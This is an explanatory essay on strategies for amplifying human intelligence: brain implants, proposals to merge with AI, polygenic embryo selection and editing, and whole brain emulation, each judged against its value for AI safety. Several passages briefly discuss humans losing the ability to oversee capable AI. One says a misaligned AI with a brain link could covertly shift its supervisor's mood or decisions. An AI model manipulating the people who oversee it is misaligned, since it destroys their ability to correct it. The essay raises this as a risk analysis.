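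Putting useful information into the brain is harder still. Benson-Tilsen argues that the fundamental problem with connecting brains to computers is that people don't know how to write code that would transform signals in ways a mind could use to think better. In one of the more promising results, published in 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, while epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes did a memory task. They played back each patient's own patterns from successful trials, and the patients' recall improved by about 35%. But epilepsy often damages memory, so this may be another case of restoring a lost function.

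#### Connecting brain tissue to brain tissue

Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about connecting neurons with other neurons, since neurons can already organise themselves around new inputs. White matter, the long-range connections between brain regions, makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. These connections take up space and energy, so he argues that evolution is unlikely to have added so many unless they mattered for thinking. Electrodes in several regions, joined by wires or optical fibre, could add more connections and might carry signals faster.

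He lists several obstacles, including the number of connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and he guesses that a major effect on problem solving would need more than a million. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about a thousandth of that. He says he doesn't know how to speed up progress, assuming Neuralink is already working on it competently.

Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so a million connections that each killed ten would destroy 10 million, or 0.06%, but the losses would all fall in the regions the implant was meant to improve. Surgery on that scale carries risks of bleeding and infection that a healthy volunteer has little reason to accept. Electrodes don't reproduce the two-way signalling of natural connections between neurons, which may be important for learning.

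Linking two people's brains might need a hundredth as many connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it will probably be feasible soon. They could exchange thoughts faster than by talking, and perhaps share impressions they can't put into words. He says these benefits alone make it worth trying, though he doubts it would greatly improve anyone's ability to solve philosophical problems.

### The proposal to merge with AI

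Musk has described a different purpose for Neuralink. He argues that people will fall behind AI because they communicate with computers slowly, by typing with their thumbs, and that a fast link to the brain would let them go along with AI as it improves. In his account, AI would become a third layer of the mind, on top of the older brain structures that produce drives and emotions and the cortex, which plans.

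Sam Altman made a related argument in *The Merge*, a blog post from December 2017. He thought that superhuman AI was coming and that two species that both want to be dominant will end up in conflict, so a merger was probably the best outcome for humanity. In his view, the merger could involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot, and it had already begun with phones and social media.

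Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs for this purpose. The company announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, with OpenAI as the largest investor. It aims to connect with neurons using molecules and to send and receive signals with ultrasound, without putting electrodes into brain tissue. If that works, it would avoid killing neurons and might make a million connections much easier to reach, but researchers would still have to work out what signals to send, which is the harder problem.

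#### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology think that improving the speed of communication is the wrong goal. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron*, they estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist at 120 words per minute, with five letters to a word, presses 10 keys per second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. They find similar rates for people playing video games, solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded and memorising packs of cards in competitions.

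The senses take in about a billion bits per second, but almost all of this is lost before a person makes a decision. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that a person with a high-speed implant would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and could do just as well with a telephone.

This estimate explains why implants help paralysed people so much but would help healthy people so little. Arbaugh's 8 bits per second is close to an able-bodied person's rate, so the user would soon limit further improvement. Willett's patient, at 62 words per minute, communicated at about 5 bits per second before subtracting errors.

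The speed at which people memorise cards or choose moves in a game suggests that the limit of 10 bits per second arises before speech and movement, and that an implant that only replaced the keyboard would not remove it. Supporters of faster interfaces can reply that the figure measures what people do, and that the limit may come from having to put every idea into words or movements. Much of the brain's work never reaches awareness, and an implant might read a half-formed idea or a feeling of unease directly. Zheng and Meister do not know why conscious thought is so slow when the neurons underneath it are so fast, so they can't rule out a device that gets round the limit.

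### Would a faster link help people control AI?

Even if engineers overcame the limit, people might still be unable to control a powerful AI, because control also requires understanding. Someone reading at 10 bits per second for eight hours takes in 288,000 bits, or about 58,000 words at the typist's rate of 5 bits per word. A single language model can write that much in under an hour. A link ten times as fast would help the reader read more of the text, but it would not help them recognise a subtle flaw in a plan that the AI understood better than they did.

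Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns this into a formal model. He assumes that a decision is authentically a person's own only if the processing that settles it happens in that person's brain. Let Φ be the brain's processing capacity and F the flow of information between the brain and the machine. The amount of authentic decision-making, D, grows with both:

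D = g(Φ, F)

The brain has to handle everything that flows through it, so F cannot exceed Φ. D therefore can never exceed g(Φ, Φ), however powerful the machine becomes. An implant could give someone enormous computing power without raising this limit.

If AI ability grows exponentially, as Kitamura assumes, it will pass any fixed limit on people's ability to decide for themselves. A method that doubled this limit would keep people ahead for only one more doubling time of AI ability, which would be one year if AI ability doubled every year. Kitamura proposes raising the brain's capacity by adding organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. He accepts that a large enough organoid might change who the person is.

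The model contains no data, and its main result follows almost directly from its assumption that only the brain's own processing counts. It also treats ability as a single quantity and assumes that people must match an AI to stay in charge of it. Heads of government routinely make decisions on the advice of experts who know far more than they do. This works partly because experts can check one another and the government can dismiss them, but either safeguard could fail against a superintelligence. So Kitamura's conclusion applies best when people have no other way to check what an AI tells them.

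A connection that carries information into the brain would also give the AI a new way to influence the person who is supposed to supervise it. People can put down a phone and think over a suspicious argument, but they might not notice a signal that changed their mood or made one option feel right. A misaligned AI would be more dangerous with this access than if it could communicate only through a screen, and so would a company or hacker who controlled the device.

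Musk argues that people who merged with AI would not be its opponents. He compares AI to the cortex, which is far more intelligent than the older parts of the brain but spends much of its effort satisfying their desires. AI might serve the whole person in the same way. But the cortex and the older parts evolved together, in bodies that survived or died as a whole. An AI that a company trains separately has no such history with its user, and a fast connection between them would not create one.

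Altman's version of a merger depends on shared interests instead of speed. His post calls for a single team whose members all care about one another's wellbeing, which is why he could count friendship with a chatbot as a form of merger. This would make people safer only if the AI cared about them, which is what alignment researchers are trying to ensure. A better interface could help those researchers by giving them richer evidence of what people want, such as doubts they feel before they can explain them. The interface would have to arrive while AI was still weak enough for people to correct.

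## What genetic studies say about raising intelligence

Drugs offer small gains at best, and nobody knows what signals an implant should send into a healthy brain. Benson-Tilsen therefore puts most of his hope in genetics. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he writes that shaping the genomes of future children "is the way that will work." His plan is to copy the variants that intelligent people tend to carry, so it depends on how well geneticists can identify those variants.

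Twin studies attribute about 60% of the variation in adult intelligence to genetic differences, and Benson-Tilsen uses a figure above 70%. But geneticists can trace only a small part of that variation to particular variants, which limits how much anyone can use genetics to raise intelligence.

### Polygenic scores

A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants. To build one, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people, estimate how much each variant goes with higher or lower results, and calculate

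score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and b is its estimated effect. Almost every effect is tiny, so a score needs a great many of them. Nucleus Genomics, an American company that sells embryo testing to parents, uses about seven million variants in its intelligence model, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

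Researchers usually measure a polygenic score's accuracy by the share of variance it predicts, which is the square of its correlation with the trait. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* reports 12% for general cognitive ability at age 25, or 9% without the variants that researchers found by studying years of education. A share of 12% means a correlation of about 0.35. If you know nothing about someone, your best guess of their IQ is 100, with an SD of 15 points. Knowing their score moves your guess up or down, but only reduces the SD to √(1 − 0.12) × 15, or about 14 points.

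### Why scores predict less between siblings

The 12% figure comes from comparing unrelated people. Parents who choose between embryos are comparing siblings, and the scores predict less well among siblings. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* measures the difference in 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins from England and Wales, followed from age 7 to 26. In early adulthood, the intelligence score had a correlation of 0.30 with general ability among unrelated people, but only 0.15 when researchers compared twins with each other, so the share of variance it explained fell from 9% to about 2%. The correlation for height fell much less, from 0.61 to 0.53.

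Among unrelated people, a polygenic score reflects more than the effects of a person's own DNA. Parents who carry variants associated with more education pass them on, but they also tend to provide a home with more money and books. Groups with different ancestry can differ in both their variants and their circumstances. People also tend to have children with partners of similar ability, which concentrates favourable variants in some families. Siblings share these advantages or disadvantages, so their scores differ almost entirely because each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA.

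The twin researchers object to calling the family part of the prediction "bias", because it helps predict how unrelated children will do. That is a fair point for a school trying to identify children who may struggle with reading. But the family part doesn't help parents choose among their embryos at a fertility clinic, because the embryos would all grow up in the same family.

A newer study by Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, addressed the problem using parents instead of twins. It adjusted the scores of 4,968 British children for both parents' scores. The variants for cognitive ability still predicted IQ, though less strongly than before the adjustment. Variants that affect schooling through other traits, such as personality, no longer had a detectable effect of their own.

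Two of their findings are more favorable to selection. The scores predicted IQ better as children grew older, and this improvement seemed to come from the children's own genes, so studies of young children may understate the effect in adults. The improvement was larger among children at the upper end of the ability range.

Rare damaging variants were associated with lower IQ, almost entirely through the child's own DNA, but their effect faded with age. Malawsky and colleagues note that samples are still too small to estimate the effect of each rare variant, so nobody can yet build an accurate genetic score from these variants.

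### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In embryo selection, a couple goes through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and the couple implants the embryo with the best score. The expected gain takes four steps to work out:

1. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 SD above the mean.
2. Full siblings vary less than strangers. Their scores have half the variance, so the SD shrinks by a factor of √2.
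3. A score that predicts 12% of variance has a correlation of √0.12 with IQ, so each SD of score is worth √0.12 SD of IQ.
4. One SD of IQ is 15 points.

Multiplying these together gives

gain = 1.54 × √0.12 × 15 / √2 ≈ 5.7 IQ points

This is the gain over an embryo picked at random, before any losses. A geneticist's critique of the industry, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates a gain of about 6 points and notes that the same person's scores on two tests taken 30 days apart differ by an average of 8 points.

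The answer depends heavily on which correlation goes into step 3. The table repeats the calculation with three.

| Correlation between score and IQ | Best of five embryos | Best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (twins compared with each other) | 1.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.35 (12% of variance among strangers) | 4.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 0.44 (Nucleus's figure for siblings) | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |

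Nucleus advertises a larger number. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced in September 2026 that the company's new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company's technical document gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The fair comparison is with an average embryo, because parents without the scores would not deliberately choose the lowest, and the document puts that gain at about 7 points.

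The company's claim that its score predicts 19% of the variance between siblings also includes a correction for noise in the short reasoning test it used. Dividing the predicted share by the test's reliability gives an estimate for the underlying ability. If the reliability is 0.6, which is plausible for a test this short, the score predicted about 11% of the variance in actual results. The correction is reasonable because an embryo's genes affect its ability, not its luck on the day of a test. But even 11% is about five times what the twin study found, and the figure comes from the company that sells the score. Larger training samples may explain much of the difference, which independent researchers could check by running the company's model on the twin study's data.

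Most couples would gain less than the formula implies. A typical IVF cycle produces about five viable embryos, and the best one may not lead to a birth. If each transfer had a 50% chance of success and the parents transferred embryos in order of score, the expected gain would fall from 5.7 points to about 4.1. The scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the DNA in the training data comes from Europeans.

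The average gain from embryo selection is a poor predictor of any one child's result. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. It also found that, in large families, most of the children with the highest polygenic score for height were not the tallest. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, a child with an expected advantage of 5.7 points would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about 65% of the time.

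For AI safety, embryo selection is a weak form of intelligence amplification used on a very small scale. Among 500 children of average parents, a gain of 5.7 points would raise the expected number with IQs above 145 from 0.7 to about 2. By 2025, only hundreds of children worldwide had been born after this kind of screening, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*. Better genetic scores would help, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would add only about 9 points even with perfect knowledge of common variants.

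### Repeated selection and the estimate of 50 points

Strong amplification would need many rounds of selection. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the best embryo, grow stem cells from it, turn those cells into eggs or sperm, and combine them with others to make the next set of embryos. Nobody would be born until the last round, so a generation could take months instead of decades.

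Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, concluded that selecting embryos once would probably not have drastic effects over 50 years, but that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes. They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. Five such rounds could add up to 65 points and ten rounds up to 130, but these two figures are upper limits because each round uses up some of the useful genetic variation.

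Their figures assume that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have an SD of 7.5 points. That would require a score that predicts half the variance in IQ. A score that predicts 12% gives an SD of only 3.7 points, so five rounds would add at most about 28 points.

Benson-Tilsen estimates a gain of 50 IQ points using today's polygenic scores. He supposes that a laboratory could produce a cell whose score is 10 SD above average, whereas choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by only about 1.1 SD. Because today's scores predict 12% of the variance in IQ, each SD of score is worth at least a third of an SD of IQ, so the gain would be more than 3.3 SD, or 50 points.

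The arithmetic is right, but it uses the correlation among strangers. With the twin study's 0.15, the same 10 SD would add about 22 points, and with Nucleus's 0.44 it would add 65. The smaller gain would bring an average person to an IQ of 122, which is useful but far from genius.

Benson-Tilsen lists several ways to make such a cell. A laboratory could edit stem cells, or assemble a genome from the best chromosomes of several cells. It could also get cells in a dish to shuffle their DNA, as cells do when they form eggs and sperm, then keep the best results and repeat. He guesses that this method would cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months, if someone first works out how to trigger the shuffling in cells that keep growing.

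#### Turning the cell into a healthy child

A cell needs more than the right genes to grow into a baby. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA, called the epigenome, which control which genes are active in the embryo. Cells that have spent a long time in a dish may have the wrong marks, and these errors can cause severe developmental disorders. Benson-Tilsen calls producing a cell with the right marks the main bottleneck. Using chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised embryos might avoid this problem, because they already have the correct marks.

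Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs they made out of stem cells, but nobody has done this in humans. Conception, a company backed by Sam Altman, is trying to make human eggs from blood cells. Its work is still at the research stage.

#### Predicting far beyond anyone who has lived

Nobody knows whether the scores still predict ability 10 SD above average. The twin researchers looked for signs that the link between score and ability weakens at the extremes and found none. But a sample of about 7,000 people is unlikely to include anyone more than 4 SD above the mean, and no human has ever been close to 10. Variants that each help a little might interfere with one another when a person has nearly all of them.

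Farm animals are the best evidence that selection can go far beyond the natural range. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 line on the same feed, and the modern birds were more than four times as heavy at eight weeks. However, breeders weighed birds in every generation and could correct their mistakes. Iterated selection would rely on predictions in every round, with no grown people to check them against. Modern meat chickens are also prone to lameness and heart failure, which breeders did not intend.

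A cautious programme could stop at 3 or 4 SD of selection, raise a small group of children, and test the prediction before going further. But each step would then add about two decades, a delay that supporters who expect AGI soon would find hard to accept.

### Editing genes in embryos and in adults

Gene editing could change variants directly, without many rounds of selection. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had altered a single gene, and the edits differed from cell to cell. Raising intelligence would require changing perhaps hundreds of variants.

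Editing also requires better knowledge of which variants affect intelligence than selection does. Many variants in a polygenic score are only markers, which have no effect themselves but are usually inherited with a nearby variant that does. Selection can still use a marker because an embryo that has it will probably have the useful variant too, but editing only the marker would have no effect.

Benson-Tilsen also considers editing the brain cells of adults, which would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The method would deliver editing molecules to neurons throughout the brain to give them variants associated with high IQ. His optimistic ceiling is about 2 or 3 SD, or 30 to 45 points, which would count as strong amplification. He expects much less benefit than from the same changes in an embryo, because childhood learning periods have passed, many of the relevant genes are no longer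 active, and some cells would not receive the edits.

Safety is a greater problem in adults than in stem cells. A laboratory can grow many edited copies of a stem cell, read their DNA and discard the damaged ones, but nobody can do this with the neurons in an adult's brain. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 30 points would take 150 edits. If each edit also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing damage, about 14% of edited cells would have at least one error. That would be more than 2 billion neurons if every neuron in the cortex received the edits.

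Current research is far from this goal. In 2025, David Liu's group and its collaborators treated a brain disease in young mice by repairing a single mutation, which they corrected in up to roughly half of the DNA they sampled from the cortex. This was an advance in delivery, and it could matter a great deal for children with such diseases. No published trial has edited the neurons of healthy people to make them smarter.

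### Side effects on other traits

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for intelligence can change other traits. AFHU, an American organisation that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, notes that the variants linked to high IQ also have some link to anorexia. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* compared siblings and found that those with more autism-linked variants had slightly higher general ability at 16, by about 1.4 IQ points per SD of the autism genetic score. Autism was the only condition whose sibling results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

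Side effects this small would hardly matter when choosing among ten embryos, but they would grow with stronger selection. If the scores for intelligence and autism had a correlation of 0.2, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the expected autism score by about 0.2 SD, and 10 SD of selection would raise it by 2 SD. Most people with a high autism score are not autistic, and many autistic people do excellent research, so this might not be harmful. A similar shift in the score for anorexia would be much more worrying.

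Benson-Tilsen's answer is to select for health and sanity as well. This is possible, but it would reduce the gain in intelligence. If parents gave equal weight to intelligence and one unrelated trait, the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos would fall from 5.7 points to about 4. Selecting for health and sanity would also protect only against side effects that geneticists know about and can predict.

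### What medical bodies advise

Professional bodies reject embryo selection for intelligence, though mostly without assessing the evidence on intelligence itself. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), an opinion from ASRM, the main American society for fertility doctors, states that nobody should use polygenic testing to choose traits such as intelligence. It treats such selection as outside reproductive medicine and does not discuss it further. Even for disease, the society thinks clinics should not offer the test routinely, and that anyone who uses it should do so under the supervision of a research ethics board.

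ESHRE, the European society for reproductive medicine, considers individual predictions highly unreliable because the range of likely outcomes is so wide. It supports the European Society of Human Genetics' 2021 position that clinical use of these scores is unproven and unethical.

These opinions don't stop clinics in the United States from selling the tests. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a Californian patient who paid Nucleus about $10,000. In September 2026, the advertising industry's own watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

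Advocates of strong amplification could accept nearly all of this criticism, since they never aimed for a gain of 5 points. But researchers can test only the small gains soon, and a large error in predicting them would make the estimate of a 50-point gain much less credible. The oldest children born after polygenic screening are just over five years old, so researchers can't compare their adult abilities with the predictions until around 2040.

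## Whether brain research also speeds up AI

Geneticists can select for intelligence without knowing how the brain produces it. Whole brain emulation, which would copy a person's brain into a computer, requires much of that knowledge. Companies could use the same knowledge to build AI, so emulation research might help them build brain-like AI before anyone can emulate a person.

### How to emulate a brain

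A simulation gives the same outputs as the thing it imitates, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

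Technicians would preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices about 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, estimates that scanning a mouse brain this way would take about 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy might cut that to 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion. It swells the tissue in a gel to many times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections between neurons.

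Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes to produce a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

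A connectome doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another or how the connections change with experience. Modellers have to add equations for both and fit them to recordings from living brains. They have good equations for what neurons do within about a second, but they know much less about the slower processes that strengthen and weaken connections over minutes or days, and most models leave these out. Benson-Tilsen notes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that people working on emulation mostly don't study the slow processes because they already have enough other problems to solve. An emulated person without these processes could not form new memories, and so would be no use as a researcher.

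The last step is to run the model. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each needs 80,000 calculations a second, the total is

8 × 10⁴ × 1.7 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second

The memo estimates that programmers could cut this by a factor of 10 to 50 by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives. Memory would then become the limit, and simulating one person's brain would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly $40,000 an hour.

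### Where the work stands

When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, brain emulation was largely theoretical. Since then, the amount of information researchers can record from neurons at once has grown about a hundredfold. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see single signals. The table shows the state of the field in late 2026, based mostly on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

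| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | Crawls in a simulated body, cannot learn |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Complete for both sexes | Predict which circuits control feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | Single circuits, such as eye control |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex |
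| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Highly simplified neurons, at 1/120 of real speed |

Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986 and still have no faithful emulation of it, so mapping is moving much faster than modelling. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the latest fly map, which covers the male's brain and nerve cord and includes 125 million connections. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published an equivalent map of a female. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports the team's finding that local circuits near the legs and wings control much of the fly's behaviour, with no single command centre in the brain. An emulation of the brain alone would miss those circuits.

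In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body and planned to emulate a mouse within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model was based on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body.

In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how his group connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically. Since a worm has no legs, the skill must have come from the trained network. The experiment doesn't prove that Eon's model is wrong, but it means that lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that anyone has copied a brain.

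Work on fish is closer to linking wiring to behaviour. Januszewski and Jain's team has released a preliminary dataset that combines the activity and wiring of one zebrafish larva's brain. The team also helped map part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain, and combined that map with other data to produce what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate's brain.

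Forecasts for mapping the whole mouse brain have changed quickly. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the map would take up to 17 years and that checking alone would cost $7–21 billion. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. Money is still a constraint. Two Harvard-led teams preparing to image ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain lost their federal grants, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Schons and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both put a human emulation a few decades away.

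### What emulated people might do for alignment

Proponents hope that emulated people could do alignment research at high speed while keeping human values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that a world with emulations would not be stable, but that emulations might help people build safe AI. Benson-Tilsen lists the advantages of a brain in software. Researchers could copy it, read all its internal signals, repeat a train of thought exactly, and test one change at a time, and its size would not be limited by a skull.

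The expected speed is probably too high. The computer must update all the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of the brain's time, and its 20,000 chips have to exchange signals between updates. To run at 100 times human speed, it would have to finish each update in one microsecond, about the time one message takes to cross the network and return. The memo estimates a limit of about five times human speed. At that speed, an hour of one emulated person's work would cost $8,000, about 40 times the rate of a senior professional. Chips designed for the purpose might do better.

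Preserving human values in an emulation is also harder than it first appears. Antidepressants, lack of sleep or a single genetic variant can change how people learn and feel. An emulation whose learning rules were slightly wrong might behave like someone who had been on a strange drug for months. Benson-Tilsen thinks the errors would fall where they would do the most harm, in the older structures beneath the cortex that produce drives and emotions. These structures are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model. Engineers might get the reasoning right first and fill in the motives with whatever seemed to work.

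A copy is also easy to steal. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that openness would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open research because they think secure computers are possible. A theft could seriously set back alignment, since a thief could copy an emulated researcher, alter the copies and make them work on capabilities.

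In his 2014 book, Bostrom treats emulation as an extra transition before superintelligent AI arrives, so the danger from that AI would still remain afterwards. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of that part of the book, gives his view that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that the effect is unclear once the second is included. Emulation looks better to people who doubt that ordinary humans can solve the control problem, and worse to people who worry about neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any particular person.

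Some invented numbers show how these worries combine. Suppose that building AI directly carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. Emulation carries a 10% risk of its own, but emulated researchers cut the risk from the AI that follows to 25%. The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%, so the total risk is 32.5%, lower than 40%. Now let p be the chance that the emulation programme leads to neuromorphic AI first, with a risk of 60%. The total becomes

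0.325 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p

which reaches 40% when p is about 27%. With these numbers, emulation is worth pursuing only if the chance of producing neuromorphic AI along the way is below about one in four.

#### Why neuromorphic AI might come first

Emulating a person's brain requires knowing both the rules by which neurons respond and learn, which are largely the same in everyone, and the wiring that makes that person unique. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that scientists will have to work out the rules only once, and will need to test them on mice before risking a human brain. A company that wants brain-like AI needs the rules and perhaps a rough plan of the wiring, but not an individual's memories. It could therefore start building that AI after the mouse tests, before a human brain had been scanned for emulation.

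Benson-Tilsen's fear that partial success could be a major advance towards AGI is therefore reasonable if the brain's rules are better than the ones AI companies already use, which the memo's author doubts. Evolution was limited to slow chemistry and a small supply of energy, and much of the brain does things that abstract thought doesn't require. But people learn language from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, and a learning rule that explained the difference would be very valuable to AI companies.

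The memo's author also doubts that emulations could arrive in time. AGI might speed up their development, but making one would still take at least six months after AGI, and more likely over a year. Emulated people would then matter only if governments held back AI in the meantime, and the author puts the chance of emulations being both useful and protected by such a moratorium at about 1%. Schons first studied emulation because he hoped it would make AI safer, but he is now less certain that it would, given how quickly AI is developing.

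### What AI has taken from neuroscience

The brain inspired the idea of artificial neural networks. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a simple machine that learned by adjusting the strength of connections between artificial neurons. Historians can trace some of neuroscience's later influences on AI in more detail, and in several cases AI also influenced neuroscience.

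#### Vision

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in small patches of the scene. Some responded only to an edge in an exact position, while others tolerated small shifts. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a computer model, the neocognitron, with alternating layers modelled on these two types of cell. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues were training a similar network to read handwritten digits, using backpropagation, a method that works backwards from each mistake to find which connections to change. Networks of this kind, called convolutional networks, later became the standard way to recognise images.

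Convolutional networks are the strongest case of brain research influencing AI after the perceptron, but engineers added a lot. The networks apply the same connections at every position in an image, which greatly reduces the training they need. The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman argued in 2024 that no brain could share connections this way. AI research later informed neuroscience in turn. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues showed that networks trained only to recognise objects predicted the responses of cells in a monkey's visual cortex better than earlier models did.

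#### Reward

Reinforcement learning has a more surprising history. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton published in 1988, is a way to learn from rewards that arrive late. The program keeps an estimate V of how much reward to expect from each situation, and after every step it calculates an error:

error = reward + γ × V(next situation) − V(current situation)

The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If things turn out better than expected, the error is positive and the program raises its estimate for the current situation. Over many repetitions, these updates pass the value of a reward back to the earliest sign that it is coming.

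Sutton drew on psychologists' experiments with animals and on a mathematical method for planning, not on recordings of brain cells. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of dopamine cells in monkeys is much like this error. At first the cells fired when a monkey received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, they fired at the signal instead, and if the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

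So neuroscience confirmed an algorithm AI researchers already had, and this later happened again. AI researchers found that programs often learn better if they predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine cells in mice seem to do this too, with some cells predicting larger rewards than others.

#### Today's leading systems

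Language models use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. It computes how much weight to give every other word when processing each one. This mechanism is called attention, a term psychologists had long used for something loosely similar, but it came from engineering. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text, then with reinforcement learning on tasks and human ratings. None of the publicly described steps depends on brain recordings. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) likewise stresses that modern AI designs differ fundamentally from brain models, despite the shared terminology.

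An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* classifies 20 major advances in AI by how much they owed to neuroscience. It rates the influence as strong for two of them, the original neural network and convolutional networks, weak for five, including temporal-difference learning, and absent for the other 13, which include every advance on the list since 2015. Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the appendix, and the ratings are judgements. A simple count also gives the neural network the same weight as the other advances, although nearly all of them build on it. Counting citations instead could overstate the influence of neuroscience, because engineers sometimes cite the brain to explain an idea they found in another way.

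The same appendix estimates how much a brain emulation project would speed up AI. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress. A project costing $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, so it would bring AI forward by about 0.2% of a year (0.03 × 0.07), or less than a day.

But emulating a person would cost more than $100 million. A programme that doubled the field's spending would, on the same figures, bring AI forward by about 11 days for every year it ran, or by five weeks if neuroscience's share were 10%, the appendix's high estimate. The calculation also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI no more than a dollar spent on any other relevant neuroscience, which Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen dispute.

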